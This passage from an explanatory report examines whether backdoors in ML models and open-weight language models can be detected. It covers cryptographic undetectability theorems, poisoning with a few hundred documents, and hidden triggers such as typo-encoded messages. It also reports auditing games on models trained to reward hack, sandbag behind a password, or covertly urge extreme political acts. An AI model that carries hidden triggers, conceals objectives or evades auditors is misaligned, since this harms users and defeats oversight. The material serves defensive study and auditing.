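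A lattice is a regular grid of points. In two dimensions, you can easily see which grid point lies closest to the origin, but in hundreds of dimensions, given only the directions that generate the grid, nobody knows an efficient way to find even its approximate distance. The theorem assumes that at least one of two standard problems of this type cannot be solved efficiently, even by a quantum computer.

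Goldwasser and colleagues used a proof by reduction instead of examining detectors one by one. This kind of proof shows that anyone who could do one task could also do another that experts believe is impossible.

1. Suppose that an auditor has an efficient test $D$ that spots the backdoor with a gap that is not negligible.
2. A mathematician receives a batch of numbers. They come either from an ordinary random source or from the source with the hidden pattern, and she wants to know which.
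3. She uses the batch as the first layer of a network and trains the output weights in the normal way. If the numbers are ordinary, she has produced exactly what an honest trainer would have produced. If they contain the pattern, she has produced exactly what the dishonest trainer would have produced.
4. She gives the network to the auditor. The auditor's verdict also answers her question, with the same gap.
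5. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues had shown in 2021 that an efficient way to tell such sources apart would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems.

If no such algorithm exists, neither does the auditor in the first step. The argument doesn't depend on how the test works, so it applies equally to gradient searches, studies of internal activations and methods not yet invented.

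The result is conditional, because nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard. But doubting it on that ground means doubting assumptions that have received close scrutiny. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that cryptographers have examined them extensively in the effort to standardize encryption that quantum computers can't break. An efficient solution to these problems would have consequences across computing, many of them larger than exposing hidden patterns in loan models. If somebody found one in 2040, auditors could test every archived copy of a network whose backdoor relied on that assumption, which is one more reason to value files that the developer cannot recall.

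The theorem is also hard to apply to a particular file of weights, because it describes what happens as $n$ grows and doesn't specify how large a network must be before auditors with real computers fail. Goldwasser and colleagues note that in practice the input has to be larger than the security parameter. A form with five short fields may be too small, though an image could easily be large enough.

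### Deeper networks

Both white-box results from 2022 concern networks with a single hidden layer. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a theorem for deeper networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must have random weights that stay fixed during training, and it must reduce the input to fewer numbers. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, like the pixel values of an image.

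With their backdoor, the key holder can alter any input substantially and barely change the network's output, which could let a forged item pass for a genuine one. The loan example involves a different type of backdoor, in which two nearly identical inputs get opposite answers.

The guarantee also differs. For a first layer that turns $n$ numbers into $m$, the gap is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses its input ten-thousandfold, this limit is around 1%. That is not negligible in the strict sense, but the limit applies to every possible test, even one with unlimited computing time, which is what "statistically undetectable" means. This half of the theorem needs no assumption about lattices.

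Even unlimited computing power would not let an auditor identify a dishonest trainer, because honest models contain the same kind of behavior. Under the three conditions, every network has pairs of distinct inputs that it maps to nearly the same output, and no efficient method can find them from the weights if the usual cryptographic assumptions hold. A dishonest trainer differs from an honest one only in knowing such a pair in advance, and that knowledge isn't in the file. An auditor with unlimited time could find a pair in either kind of model, so finding one would show nothing about the trainer.

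Bogdanov and colleagues also criticize the 2022 lattice-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, who had argued that the changes that activate it were far smaller than those needed to fool an ordinary classifier. But Goldwasser and colleagues had not analyzed whether an outsider without the key could find changes just as small. An outsider can efficiently find even smaller ones, an observation that Bogdanov and colleagues credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. This does not affect the proof that the backdoor is undetectable, but it weakens the claim that the key gives Snoogle a special power, since a clever applicant could find a smaller change without paying for the service. In the 2026 theorem the key does give such a power, and the advantage grows exponentially with the ratio $n/m$.

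A developer could also use the same key to prove that it trained a network. It would reveal the hidden pair, and anyone could confirm the claim by running the network on two inputs. If an employee leaked the key, outsiders could verify it in seconds. Because nobody could feasibly have found the pair in the weights, the key would be strong evidence that someone involved in the training had planted it. The insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Tibetan clients offered no such evidence of intent.

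| Result | Models covered | What the auditor may use | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first theorem | Any | Questions and answers only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second theorem | Random Fourier features, one hidden layer | All weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU claim (proof sketched) | Simple random ReLU networks, one hidden layer | All weights and training data | Planted clique conjecture |
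| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deeper networks that meet three conditions | All weights and unlimited computing time | None for undetectability; standard cryptographic assumptions for the key's advantage |

### Failing to find a backdoor and showing that there is none

Suppose a government wants a certificate that a model has no backdoor, and hires a laboratory whose efficient procedure $C$ either accepts or rejects each model. The procedure is itself a test in the sense of the definition, so for a white-box undetectable backdoor

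$$\Pr[C \text{ accepts } \tilde h] \;\ge\; \Pr[C \text{ accepts } h] - \text{a negligible amount}$$

If the laboratory accepts 95% of honest models, it will also accept about 95% of backdoored ones. To avoid certifying any backdoored model, it would have to reject almost every honest model produced by the same training method.

The audit's certificate is therefore no evidence that a model lacks this type of backdoor. If one in a hundred such models had a backdoor before the audit, one in a hundred of the models that pass will have one too. Adding computers or staff would not change this as long as the procedure remains efficient.

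A clean result is still evidence against ordinary backdoors. Suppose again that one model in a hundred has a backdoor, and that the hypothetical detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If all the backdoors are of the kind the detector was built for, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. If half of them are undetectable, it lowers the chance only to about 0.56%. Even if the detector caught every ordinary backdoor, the chance would still be about 0.5%, because models with undetectable backdoors pass at the same rate as models without backdoors.

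The strength of a clean audit as evidence therefore depends on how many developers use undetectable methods, which the audit can't measure. An auditor can report that several good methods found nothing, but to conclude that the model has no planted behavior, they would need some other reason to exclude the undetectable kind, such as a proof that the training method leaves no room for it.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that when someone uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer, "the risks associated with a potential planted backdoor must be assumed". This is reasonable advice for a cautious bank, but it is broad as a summary of the theorems, because the result for arbitrary models does not cover auditors who read the weights. The researchers also call their white-box result a proof of concept, and point out that developers normally train all the layers of a network after choosing its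 random starting values.

### The position in 2026

Recent writers have extended the argument from classifiers to the models that companies download and build into their products, though whether the theorems apply to language models is a separate question. *ServeGuard* (2026) deals with third-party components that arrive as weights, such as adapters (small add-ons that modify an existing model). It cites the theorems to support the statement that backdoors can be "provably undetectable from the weights under explicit hardness assumptions". It also claims that without a declared reference direction, "weight-space detection has no sound target". The first statement is accurate, but the second is much more general than the theorems, which concern particular training methods.

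*ServeGuard* proposes that the publisher build an adapter so that a specified hidden channel cannot exist, and then prove this to the recipient. This avoids the need for detection because the evidence comes from how the publisher built the adapter. However, it requires the publisher's cooperation, which an open-weight release was supposed to make unnecessary.

Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN reaches a similar conclusion for different, practical reasons. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), he writes that open weights permit more independent analysis but "do not certify benign training". He argues that triggers that depend on a set of permissions or several turns of conversation leave too many combinations to test, that an auditor may have no clean version of the model for comparison, and that nobody has a reliable general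 method for reading a model's policy from its weights. He considers one scanner's results a significant advance but writes that it "cannot certify a large frontier checkpoint".

Better tools could weaken Matsuoka's argument, since researchers may learn to read weights and may find faster ways to search for triggers. Such progress would not help against a backdoor that the theorems cover. But Matsuoka's argument applies to the large models people use, regardless of how the first layer works.

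Neither argument is evidence that any released model has a backdoor. A theorem that a dishonest developer could hide something does not show how many developers are dishonest. Researchers have also planted backdoors in their own models, and Matsuoka warns against presenting these experiments as evidence that a particular release is malicious.

### Backdoors that remain open to discovery

The theorems also do not imply that every backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that a trainer could meet their white-box standard by tampering with the training data, because spectral methods were already good at finding the traces this leaves.

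A theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) sets another limit on hidden triggers. It covers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. The attacker uses the labels to mark which inputs should set off the bad behavior, and ordinary training installs the backdoor. For this to work, the training procedure must learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

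Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded with the easy rule, but neither did better than chance with the rule based on a hard cryptographic problem.

This theorem is about recovering a trigger, not flagging a model as suspect, and it assumes that the defender already has labeled examples of the trigger. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply these examples. They might come from an incident or from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, so an auditor who has never seen the backdoor activate gains little from the theorem.

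The theorem also assumes that the secret rule affects only the labels. It doesn't cover rules introduced through the random numbers or through direct changes to the weights, both of which a model's original developer controls. Kaneko adds that Christiano and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker who can choose the model's function directly can create backdoors that no defense works against. The developer has that freedom, unlike an outsider who slips doctored examples into a dataset.

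## The case for publishing training data and code as well

A developer that plants behavior in a model has to do it at some point while making the model. Supporters of the third position build on this fact. They accept that weights are hard to read, but point out that weights are only the outcome of a process whose ingredients are much easier to read. In symbols,

$$w = T(D, C, s)$$

where $T$ is the training run and the weights $w$ depend on the data $D$, the code $C$ and the random numbers $s$. If the developer planted something, the cause lies in $D$, $C$ or $s$. (A developer could also alter the weights by hand afterwards, but a complete training record would include that step.) An auditor should therefore examine the cause as well as the result.

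### What an auditor gains from the record

Training data is finite, so an auditor can search all of it by computer, even though it may run to trillions of tokens. For example, a bank that has only the weights must guess which of countless prompts might activate a backdoor. If it also has the data, it can search for its own name and the names of its files and software, then read the results.

Training data and code could also help show whether a developer planted a behavior intentionally. CrowdStrike could not determine why DeepSeek-R1 wrote weaker code for Tibetan clients. With DeepSeek's data and code, outsiders could count the programming examples connected with Tibet to test the theory that the model had seen too few good ones. They could also read the material that DeepSeek used to make the model comply with Chinese rules. Finding a set of training examples with insecure code for Tibetan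 clients would strongly suggest that the behavior was deliberate.

Outsiders can repeat part of a model's training if its developer publishes enough of the training record. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* using Pythia, whose makers had published the code, the checkpoints and the internal state of the training program. To study how doctored data affects a model, they resumed training a model with 6.9 billion weights from its halfway point and changed the data that followed. An auditor could use the same method to remove suspect documents and train again. If the behavior disappeared, that would be direct evidence that those documents had caused it.

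Published data may also supply the labeled examples that the defender in Kaneko's theorem needs to learn a trigger. The auditor would still have to work out which of the model's trained responses are bad.

### Supporters and current practice

Schneier's remark that training data is the true source code of a neural network sums up this position. The developers of Pythia, Olmo and LLM360's models have published their training data and code, and Casper and colleagues cite all three projects as examples of open research. In their 2026 paper on open-weight models, they write that managing the risks of such models will take openness about research, methods and evaluations, "not just weights". They argue for better science in general and don't claim that published data would expose a backdoor.

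Most developers are far from doing this. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten model families, the most downloaded from each of ten organizations that released models in 2025, for discussion of selecting training data for safety. Four reports had none, including those for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. The reports on Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 had one to three sentences, and only the report on IBM's Granite 3.3 had a dedicated section. The researchers note that a developer may do this work without reporting it. But outsiders who can't read even a description of the data can't search it for planted examples.

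A dishonest developer could refuse to publish its training data and code, but its refusal would be stronger evidence of dishonesty if most honest developers published theirs. At present a refusal would be almost no evidence, because honest developers also refuse, for commercial and legal reasons. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 1% of developers are dishonest, and that all of them refuse, along with 95% of honest developers. A refusal then raises the probability that a developer is dishonest from 1% to only about 1.05%. If only 10% of honest developers refused, it would raise the probability to about 9%.

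### Audits with and without the training data

Researchers test auditing methods with games in which one team trains a hidden behavior into a model and another team tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game in 2025 that several later studies build on. They trained a model to reward hack, which means pursuing a high score from the grading used in training instead of doing the task as intended, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four auditing teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but that a tool for breaking its internal numerical values into recognizable concepts could recover the objective. The teams had different kinds of access, so their success rate doesn't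 measure how much the training data, or any other single resource, contributed.

Unlike that game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models designed to attract suspicion. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during tests. The auditors received five models, two of which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were innocent, but the opposing team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors did not know how the models had been trained. After 160 person-hours of questioning the models and measuring their internal values, they classified one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three innocent ones. After another 80 person-hours, in which they were allowed to train the models further, they got two right, compared with an average of two and a half for coin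 flips.

Taylor and colleagues changed what the auditors could do to the models but never gave them the training data. That data would probably have helped most with the innocent models. An auditor who finds thousands of training examples full of double negatives has a harmless explanation for a model's strange phrasing.

*AuditBench* covers many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They had an AI agent investigate each model with different tools, but without access to the model's training data. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of its attempts. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which gave the model many fragments of plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal values did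 worse than this best tool.

That tool was most successful with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. Another tool, which had the model write the user's side of a conversation, exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had featured such users, and this led the agent to the behavior. So at least some of the most successful methods work by getting a model to repeat traces of its training data, which an auditor who has the data can read directly. When Sheshadri and colleagues made the models harder to question, these methods lost most of their advantage on those trained with sample conversations, but the training data would be no harder to read.

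None of these games compares the same auditors with and without the data. Lamerton and Roger come closest. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage users to commit extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician. The models did this only with users who already held extreme views. The behavior appeared in about 70% of conversations written to test for it.

The researchers then gave auditors more information in stages. The auditors first knew that a model might have a hidden objective, then that it might be secretly loyal to someone, and then which condition activated the loyalty. They could only send text and read the answers, and five standard techniques found nothing at any of these three stages. When the auditors knew which politician to ask about, the best combination of technique and model succeeded in 17% of 30 answers.

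Lamerton and Roger also had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read samples of the training data and rate how concerning each conversation was. They drew 100 conversations from each of three mixtures, in which planted examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the total. Of the conversations with the highest rating, five of seven were planted in the first sample, three of five in the second and one of three in the third. An auditor who read even one of these planted conversations would have known what kind of behavior to look for. By contrast, auditors who questioned the models trained on these mixtures found almost nothing, even when they knew which politician was involved.

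This is the most direct evidence that training data can reveal planted behavior that questioning the model does not, but the samples are tiny and the planted conversations were unusually easy to recognize. A reader without special training can see that a chatbot encouraging political violence is alarming, but insecure code for one bank would look like the sloppy code common online. The experiment also didn't test any method that examines the weights, so it doesn't show that reviewing data works better than those methods.

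### A few documents among millions

In these experiments, planted examples made up at least 3% of the data, but a developer could succeed with a far smaller share. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents into their pretraining data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase. One hundred documents were not enough for any model, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

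The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The share of the text that this represents depends on how much else the model reads:

| Training text | Total tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Planted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1 in 29,000 |
| Model with 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 in 620,000 |
| Olmo 3's pretraining pool, if 250 documents were still enough | 9 trillion | 0.000005% | 1 in 21 million |

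The training text for the 13-billion-weight model would fill 2.6 million books of 100,000 tokens each, and the planted text would fill about four.

Reading at random would be hopeless. If the ordinary documents were as long as the planted ones, the 13-billion-weight model would have read about 155 million of them. To have a 95% chance of including even one planted document in the sample, an auditor would need to draw $n$ documents such that

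$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{620{,}000}\right)^{n} = 0.95$$

which gives about 1.9 million. At a minute each, that is more than 15 years of full-time reading, and the reader would still have to recognize the document on seeing it.

A language model could read all the training data. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, reading 260 billion tokens would cost $26,000, and reading Olmo 3's pool would cost $900,000. Casper and colleagues mention a filter for dangerous material that used less than 1% as much computing power as the training run that followed. Mistakes are a larger problem than cost. In each of Lamerton and Roger's three samples, the monitor gave its highest rating to two harmless conversations, or about 2% of the harmless ones. It gave the same rating to roughly 40% of the planted ones, an estimate based on how many each sample should have contained. At those rates, a search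 through 155 million documents would flag about three million harmless documents and 100 planted ones.

A second and third check of the flagged documents would leave fewer to read, but the checks would not make their mistakes independently, because a harmless document that looks alarming once will often look alarming again. If the mistakes were independent, about 1,200 harmless documents and 16 planted ones would remain after the third check, and a small team could read those in a week. The multi-stage filter that Casper and colleagues describe still threw out many harmless documents.

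The tiny share of planted text in the data is much less of a problem for someone who knows what to look for. A computer can find every occurrence of a bank's name in nine trillion tokens about as reliably as in nine thousand. Published data therefore best protects organizations that suspect they are a target and can list the words that would identify them. It is less useful to a government that wants to know whether a model contains anything planted at all.

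Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says the figure of 250 may not hold for larger models or more harmful behavior, and that earlier work found it harder to make models write flawed code or drop their safeguards. Lamerton and Roger needed dozens of times as many examples to plant a political loyalty as to plant a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase. Subtler planted behavior may therefore leave more text for an auditor to find. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, and they did not test whether theirs would survive realistic post-training. This is a bigger concern for an outsider who doctors web pages than for the original developer, which controls every stage of training.

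Anthropic describes this kind of attack as somewhat favorable to the defender, because the defender can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has chosen the documents. This advantage applies only partly when the developer is the suspect, because nobody inside the company is defending the data and the developer knows which screening tools exist when preparing it. But outsiders can still examine published data, like published weights, with better tools developed later.

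Finding a planted document does not show who wrote it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an outsider could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset, which is well over a thousand times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-weight model. A doctored page from the public web is therefore weak evidence against the developer, much weaker than a doctored example in a post-training dataset written by the developer's own staff. If the developer published its data with a record of where each document came from, auditors could tell these cases apart.

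### Training data that looks harmless

So far the auditor has been looking for documents that display the bad behavior. Several studies suggest that there may be none to find.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning," which Lamerton and Roger summarize as the transfer of behavioral traits through data that seems innocuous. A model could pick up a trait this way even if a human reader, or an automatic monitor that judges each document by its content, approved every document. Lamerton and Roger warn that such data might evade their own monitor entirely.

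An auditor reviewing training data therefore needs to know where each document came from as well as what it says. Developers now train models partly on text written by other models. If one model can pass a trait to another through text that looks innocent, the auditor should ask which model wrote the text and whether anyone has examined that model. Open-weight releases usually omit this information. It matters for models such as the smaller DeepSeek model that CrowdStrike tested, which probably picked up some of its biases from R1's answers.

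Jan Betley and colleagues reported a different problem in December 2025, which they call inductive backdoors. In Lamerton and Roger's summary, these arise when a model generalizes from training examples that are each benign on their own. The harm comes from the rule that the examples teach together, so an auditor who judged each document separately would accept them all. To find the backdoor, the auditor would have to predict what a model will learn from the whole collection, and Casper and colleagues list almost exactly this as an unsolved problem. They ask whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved, and note that nobody has a practical theory for predicting what a model will learn from a given dataset.

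A text search can also miss planted behavior. Souly and colleagues cite work by Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned how to respond to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data. They conclude that defenders can't rely on filtering data alone to rule out backdoors. If a bank searches the data for its own name and finds nothing, it has ruled out the simplest and perhaps most likely way of targeting it, but other ways remain possible.

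These results limit what an auditor can conclude from clean data. Finding planted examples is strong evidence of planting and may reveal the trigger. A review that finds none rules out only planting through examples that the reviewers or their tools could recognize. Rebuilding the model from the same data would not necessarily be safer, because the new model could learn the same hidden rule.

### What the training code adds

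Data reveals what a model read, but the code determines what the model learned from it. The difference is largest in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and the training program scores them. The program looks for weights that make the average score as high as possible:

$$\max_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_w(\cdot \mid x)} \big[\, r(x,y) \,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, $y$ is the model's answer, and $r$ is the reward. A published dataset for this stage may contain only the prompts. The answers exist only if the developer saved them in its logs, and the reward is defined in the code. In the bank example, the dataset could be an ordinary list of programming tasks while the reward favored flawed answers for one customer. Reading the prompts would not reveal this, but a programmer who read the reward definition might notice it in minutes.

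Some training methods use examples of both what the model should do and what it should avoid. Sheshadri and colleagues used one such method on half of their models. If an auditor finds a thousand conversations containing insecure code, the developer may have been teaching the model to write such code or to avoid writing it. The auditor can tell which by checking the labels and the code that interprets them.

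Readers of the final dataset also can't see what was filtered out. A developer could remove every document critical of its own products, and nobody would notice by reading what was left. The filter's code shows what it removes, and anyone who also has the unfiltered collection can run the code and read the rejected documents. Outsiders can do this for Olmo 3, whose larger data pools are public. They may still be unable to tell how a filter affected the model. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether removing text about one subject can substantially change a model's abilities in another.

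Code can be much easier to review than data because it is shorter and written for people to read. But important parts of training often depend on components that nobody can read. In many training runs, the reward comes from a second neural network, called a reward model, which has learned to imitate human ratings. The code then shows only that the program gets a score from this network. According to Souly and colleagues, researchers have studied how to backdoor a language model by tampering with the ratings used to train its reward model. An auditor would therefore need the reward model and its training data, and would have the same questions about it as about the main model.

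| Source of the planted behavior | What the data reveals | What the code reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that display it | The examples, if someone finds them | How often the program used them, and whether it rewarded or discouraged them |
| Examples that each look harmless | Little, if reviewers judge one document at a time | Which model wrote them, if the code for producing them is included |
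| A rule in the reward | Only the prompts | The rule |
| A reward model | The ratings it learned from, if published | That training used a reward model, but not what it favors |
| Removal of documents | Nothing, unless the unfiltered collection is public | The filter's rule |
| Random numbers with a hidden pattern | Nothing | How the program produced the numbers |

The published code must also be the code that the developer ran. The public xz repository, for example, lacked the script that activated the backdoor. Everything in the table assumes that the published data and code are the real ones, and verifying that is a separate problem.

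The last row concerns the white-box undetectable backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. Publishing the data does not defeat it because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes, the auditor in their proof already has the data. Publishing the code and the random seed could help. A seed is a short number from which a standard program produces all the "random" numbers for a training run. If the developer publishes the seed and uses a well-known program, anyone can generate the numbers again and check that they match the first layer of the network. To pass this check with a backdoor in place, the developer would need a seed that happened to produce its hidden pattern, and it would have practically no chance of finding one for a pattern spread over thousands of numbers. Drawing the seed from a public lottery after the data and code are fixed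 would prevent the developer from choosing it at all.

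## Whether the theorems cover the language models that developers release

Checking the seed would expose the 2022 backdoor because its hidden pattern lies in random numbers that training never changes. A language model also starts from random numbers, but training changes nearly all of them. Models such as Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 are transformers, the standard design for language models. They differ in several ways from the networks in the theorems, so the theorems may not apply to them.

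### How a language model differs from the networks in the theorems

| Condition | White-box theorem on random Fourier features | Typical open-weight language model |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Dishonest | Dishonest, by hypothesis |
| Layers | One hidden layer, which stays random | Dozens of layers, all of which training changes |
| Input | Numbers that can change slightly | Tokens from a fixed list |
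| Output | One of two answers | A probability for every possible next token |
| Size | Grows without limit | Fixed |
| Honest training | Specified in advance | Usually secret, with no agreed standard |

When the developer is the suspect, the condition about the trainer holds by hypothesis. The other conditions fit badly.

The most important difference between the theorem's networks and released language models is in their layers. Suppose that a developer takes a transformer's starting values from a source with a hidden pattern and then trains the model normally. If nobody can efficiently tell that source from an ordinary one, then nobody can efficiently tell the finished models apart, by the same reduction as in the original proof, so this part of the proof also applies to deep trained networks. But the secret key is guaranteed to work only if the first layer still contains the pattern, and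 after trillions of tokens of training the key might do nothing. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues named a backdoor that begins in the random starting values and survives training as a natural goal for later research.

Text inputs are another obstacle to applying the theorems to language models. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds the same small numbers to every input. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* points out that the changed input must still mean something to the model. A loan amount can rise by a few cents, but a word such as "Tibet" can't be changed by a small amount and remain a word. Models that also accept images would allow such changes, because pixels are numbers, but the image would still pass through trained layers.

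A model with billions of weights has plenty of room for a hidden pattern, but a theorem about what happens as size grows without limit guarantees nothing about a model of any fixed size.

The cryptographic assumption is a smaller concern because Vafa and colleagues later gave a simpler proof that works under assumptions about ordinary computers as well as quantum ones. In September 2026, Michael Collins and colleagues built the 2022 backdoor with common scientific software and found no detectable difference between backdoored and clean models, but they did not try to reproduce the lattice proof.

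The July 2026 theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues covers deeper networks, but only if the first layer stays random and reduces the input to fewer numbers. The first layer of a transformer is a table with one row of numbers for each token, and training sets those numbers. An auditor who suspected that two tokens had nearly identical rows could compare all the rows.

### Undetectable compared with what

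The bank's contract with Snoogle specifies what counts as honest training. No such agreement exists for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Each developer chooses its own mixture of data, filters and rewards, and may change them for the next model. Until someone defines honest training for a frontier model, nobody can state a theorem that no test can tell it from an honestly trained one.

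This does not help the auditor, who also needs to know what honest training would have produced. If one layer has unusually large weights, the developer may have planted something there or simply used an unusual step size. A dishonest developer can describe almost any procedure as its normal one.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes the same gap mathematically. The 2022 white-box result concerns weights drawn from a known random distribution, which an auditor can compare a model's weights against. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of a trained model's weights. Deep networks add another difficulty, because any hidden signal must pass through many layers that affect one another.

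*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) comes closest to a theorem about ordinary trained networks, but its formal proof covers only an idealized setting. It argues that finding the backdoor in a real trained network would be computationally impractical, but this is a conjecture and applies only when a customer hands the training over to an outside service. According to the paper, a full proof would probably need a mathematical description of the weights that training produces. In experiments, defenses that examine the weights failed to stop the backdoor. This is weaker evidence than a theorem, because somebody may invent a better defense.

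### A theorem about obfuscated language models

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing a different honest procedure, in which the developer trains a model in any way it likes and then obfuscates it before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how it works. If honest developers do this, a dishonest one can plant a backdoor in a neural network or language model, and no efficient test can detect it, even with access to all the weights.

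The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This strong form of obfuscation rewrites programs so that if two of them are the same size and produce the same output for every input, no efficient test can distinguish their rewritten versions. Cryptographers have shown how to construct it from well-studied assumptions.

Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscation in 2022 but doubted that its guarantee was strong enough. The guarantee covers only programs that always behave identically, and a backdoored model behaves differently when someone uses the trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues address this with an intermediate model that contains a lock with no key. Because the lock can never open, this model behaves exactly like a clean one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The backdoored model contains a similar lock with a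 key. Telling the two locks apart would require telling truly random numbers from the output of a secure random-number program, which no efficient test can do. An auditor therefore can't tell the clean model from the backdoored one.

For language models, the key is a secret message hidden in the prompt. The researchers give the example of a pattern of typos, where the normal spelling of a word stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. When the right message is present, the output comes from a second, malicious model inside the first. The theorem assumes that a suitable way of hiding messages in text exists. It also lacks the protection against copying that the researchers proved for classifiers, so someone who deciphered one such prompt could reuse the secret. A bank could have another language model correct the typos first, but the researchers expect a modified backdoor could get around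 this.

An auditor could also ask why the developer obfuscated the model. The theorem shows that a backdoored model can look like an honest model that has been obfuscated, not that it can look like an ordinary transformer. The procedure converts the model into a logical circuit, obfuscates the circuit and turns it back into a network. The resulting file would stand out because open-weight models normally have a familiar design that public software can run and other developers can adapt.

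Kalavasis and colleagues say honest developers might obfuscate a model to protect their intellectual property or to stop people from extracting private training data. These reasons make sense for a company that wants customers to run its model without learning how it works, but they are less convincing for a developer that publishes weights so that others can study and build on them. If many honest developers used obfuscation, it would be weaker evidence of wrongdoing, just as refusing to publish training data is weak evidence today because most developers refuse. But *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls indistinguishability obfuscation impractical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical, so a dishonest developer could not yet point to honest developers who release obfuscated models.

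### What further training and added noise can do

A bank that cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. People who download open-weight models often train them further, and this might damage a backdoor even if nobody knows where it is.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this can fail completely. Any neural network has a counterpart of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same answers but doesn't change under further training. In the notation of training, the gradient is zero for every choice of error $L$:

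$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 0 \quad\text{for every weight } w$$

The counterpart model has enough redundancy that changing any single weight leaves its answers the same, so the gradient for each weight is zero. Each training step moves a weight by a multiple of its gradient, so no number of steps has any effect. A backdoor based on digital signatures would therefore survive this training.

However, a language model with this property would soon attract attention, because a company that trained it on its own documents would find that the model had learned nothing. The theorem is most threatening to a customer who applies a little extra training as a precaution and never checks whether the model has changed. The 2022 paper left open how far a trainer could make the white-box undetectable backdoors resist further training. The proof that they are undetectable therefore does not assure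 a dishonest developer that they would survive a customer's adjustments.

The bank can also add noise to the input. It makes several copies of a loan application, each with small random changes, and averages the model's answers. If these changes are much larger than the one that activates the backdoor, the doctored application and the original receive nearly the same average. This works however the trainer designed the model, and it needs only a constant number of extra runs. Accuracy also stays about the same if the correct answers vary smoothly from one application to the next.

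The bank must know roughly how large the secret change can be. A trainer who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. Adding more noise to counter this makes the model less accurate, and in the extreme case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor would make the model useless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) add in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a trainer can target one input and corrupt the answers to everything near it. The model would then give the wrong answer for every noisy copy of that input, while its overall accuracy would barely change.

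For text, the closest equivalent to adding noise is rewording the prompt or correcting its spelling. This could destroy a message hidden in typos, but it would not help if the trigger were the bank's name, because the model needs the name to do its task.

### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

The 2022 theorems concern an auditor who has to judge a model before anyone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a defender with the easier task of deciding whether a particular input is the trigger.

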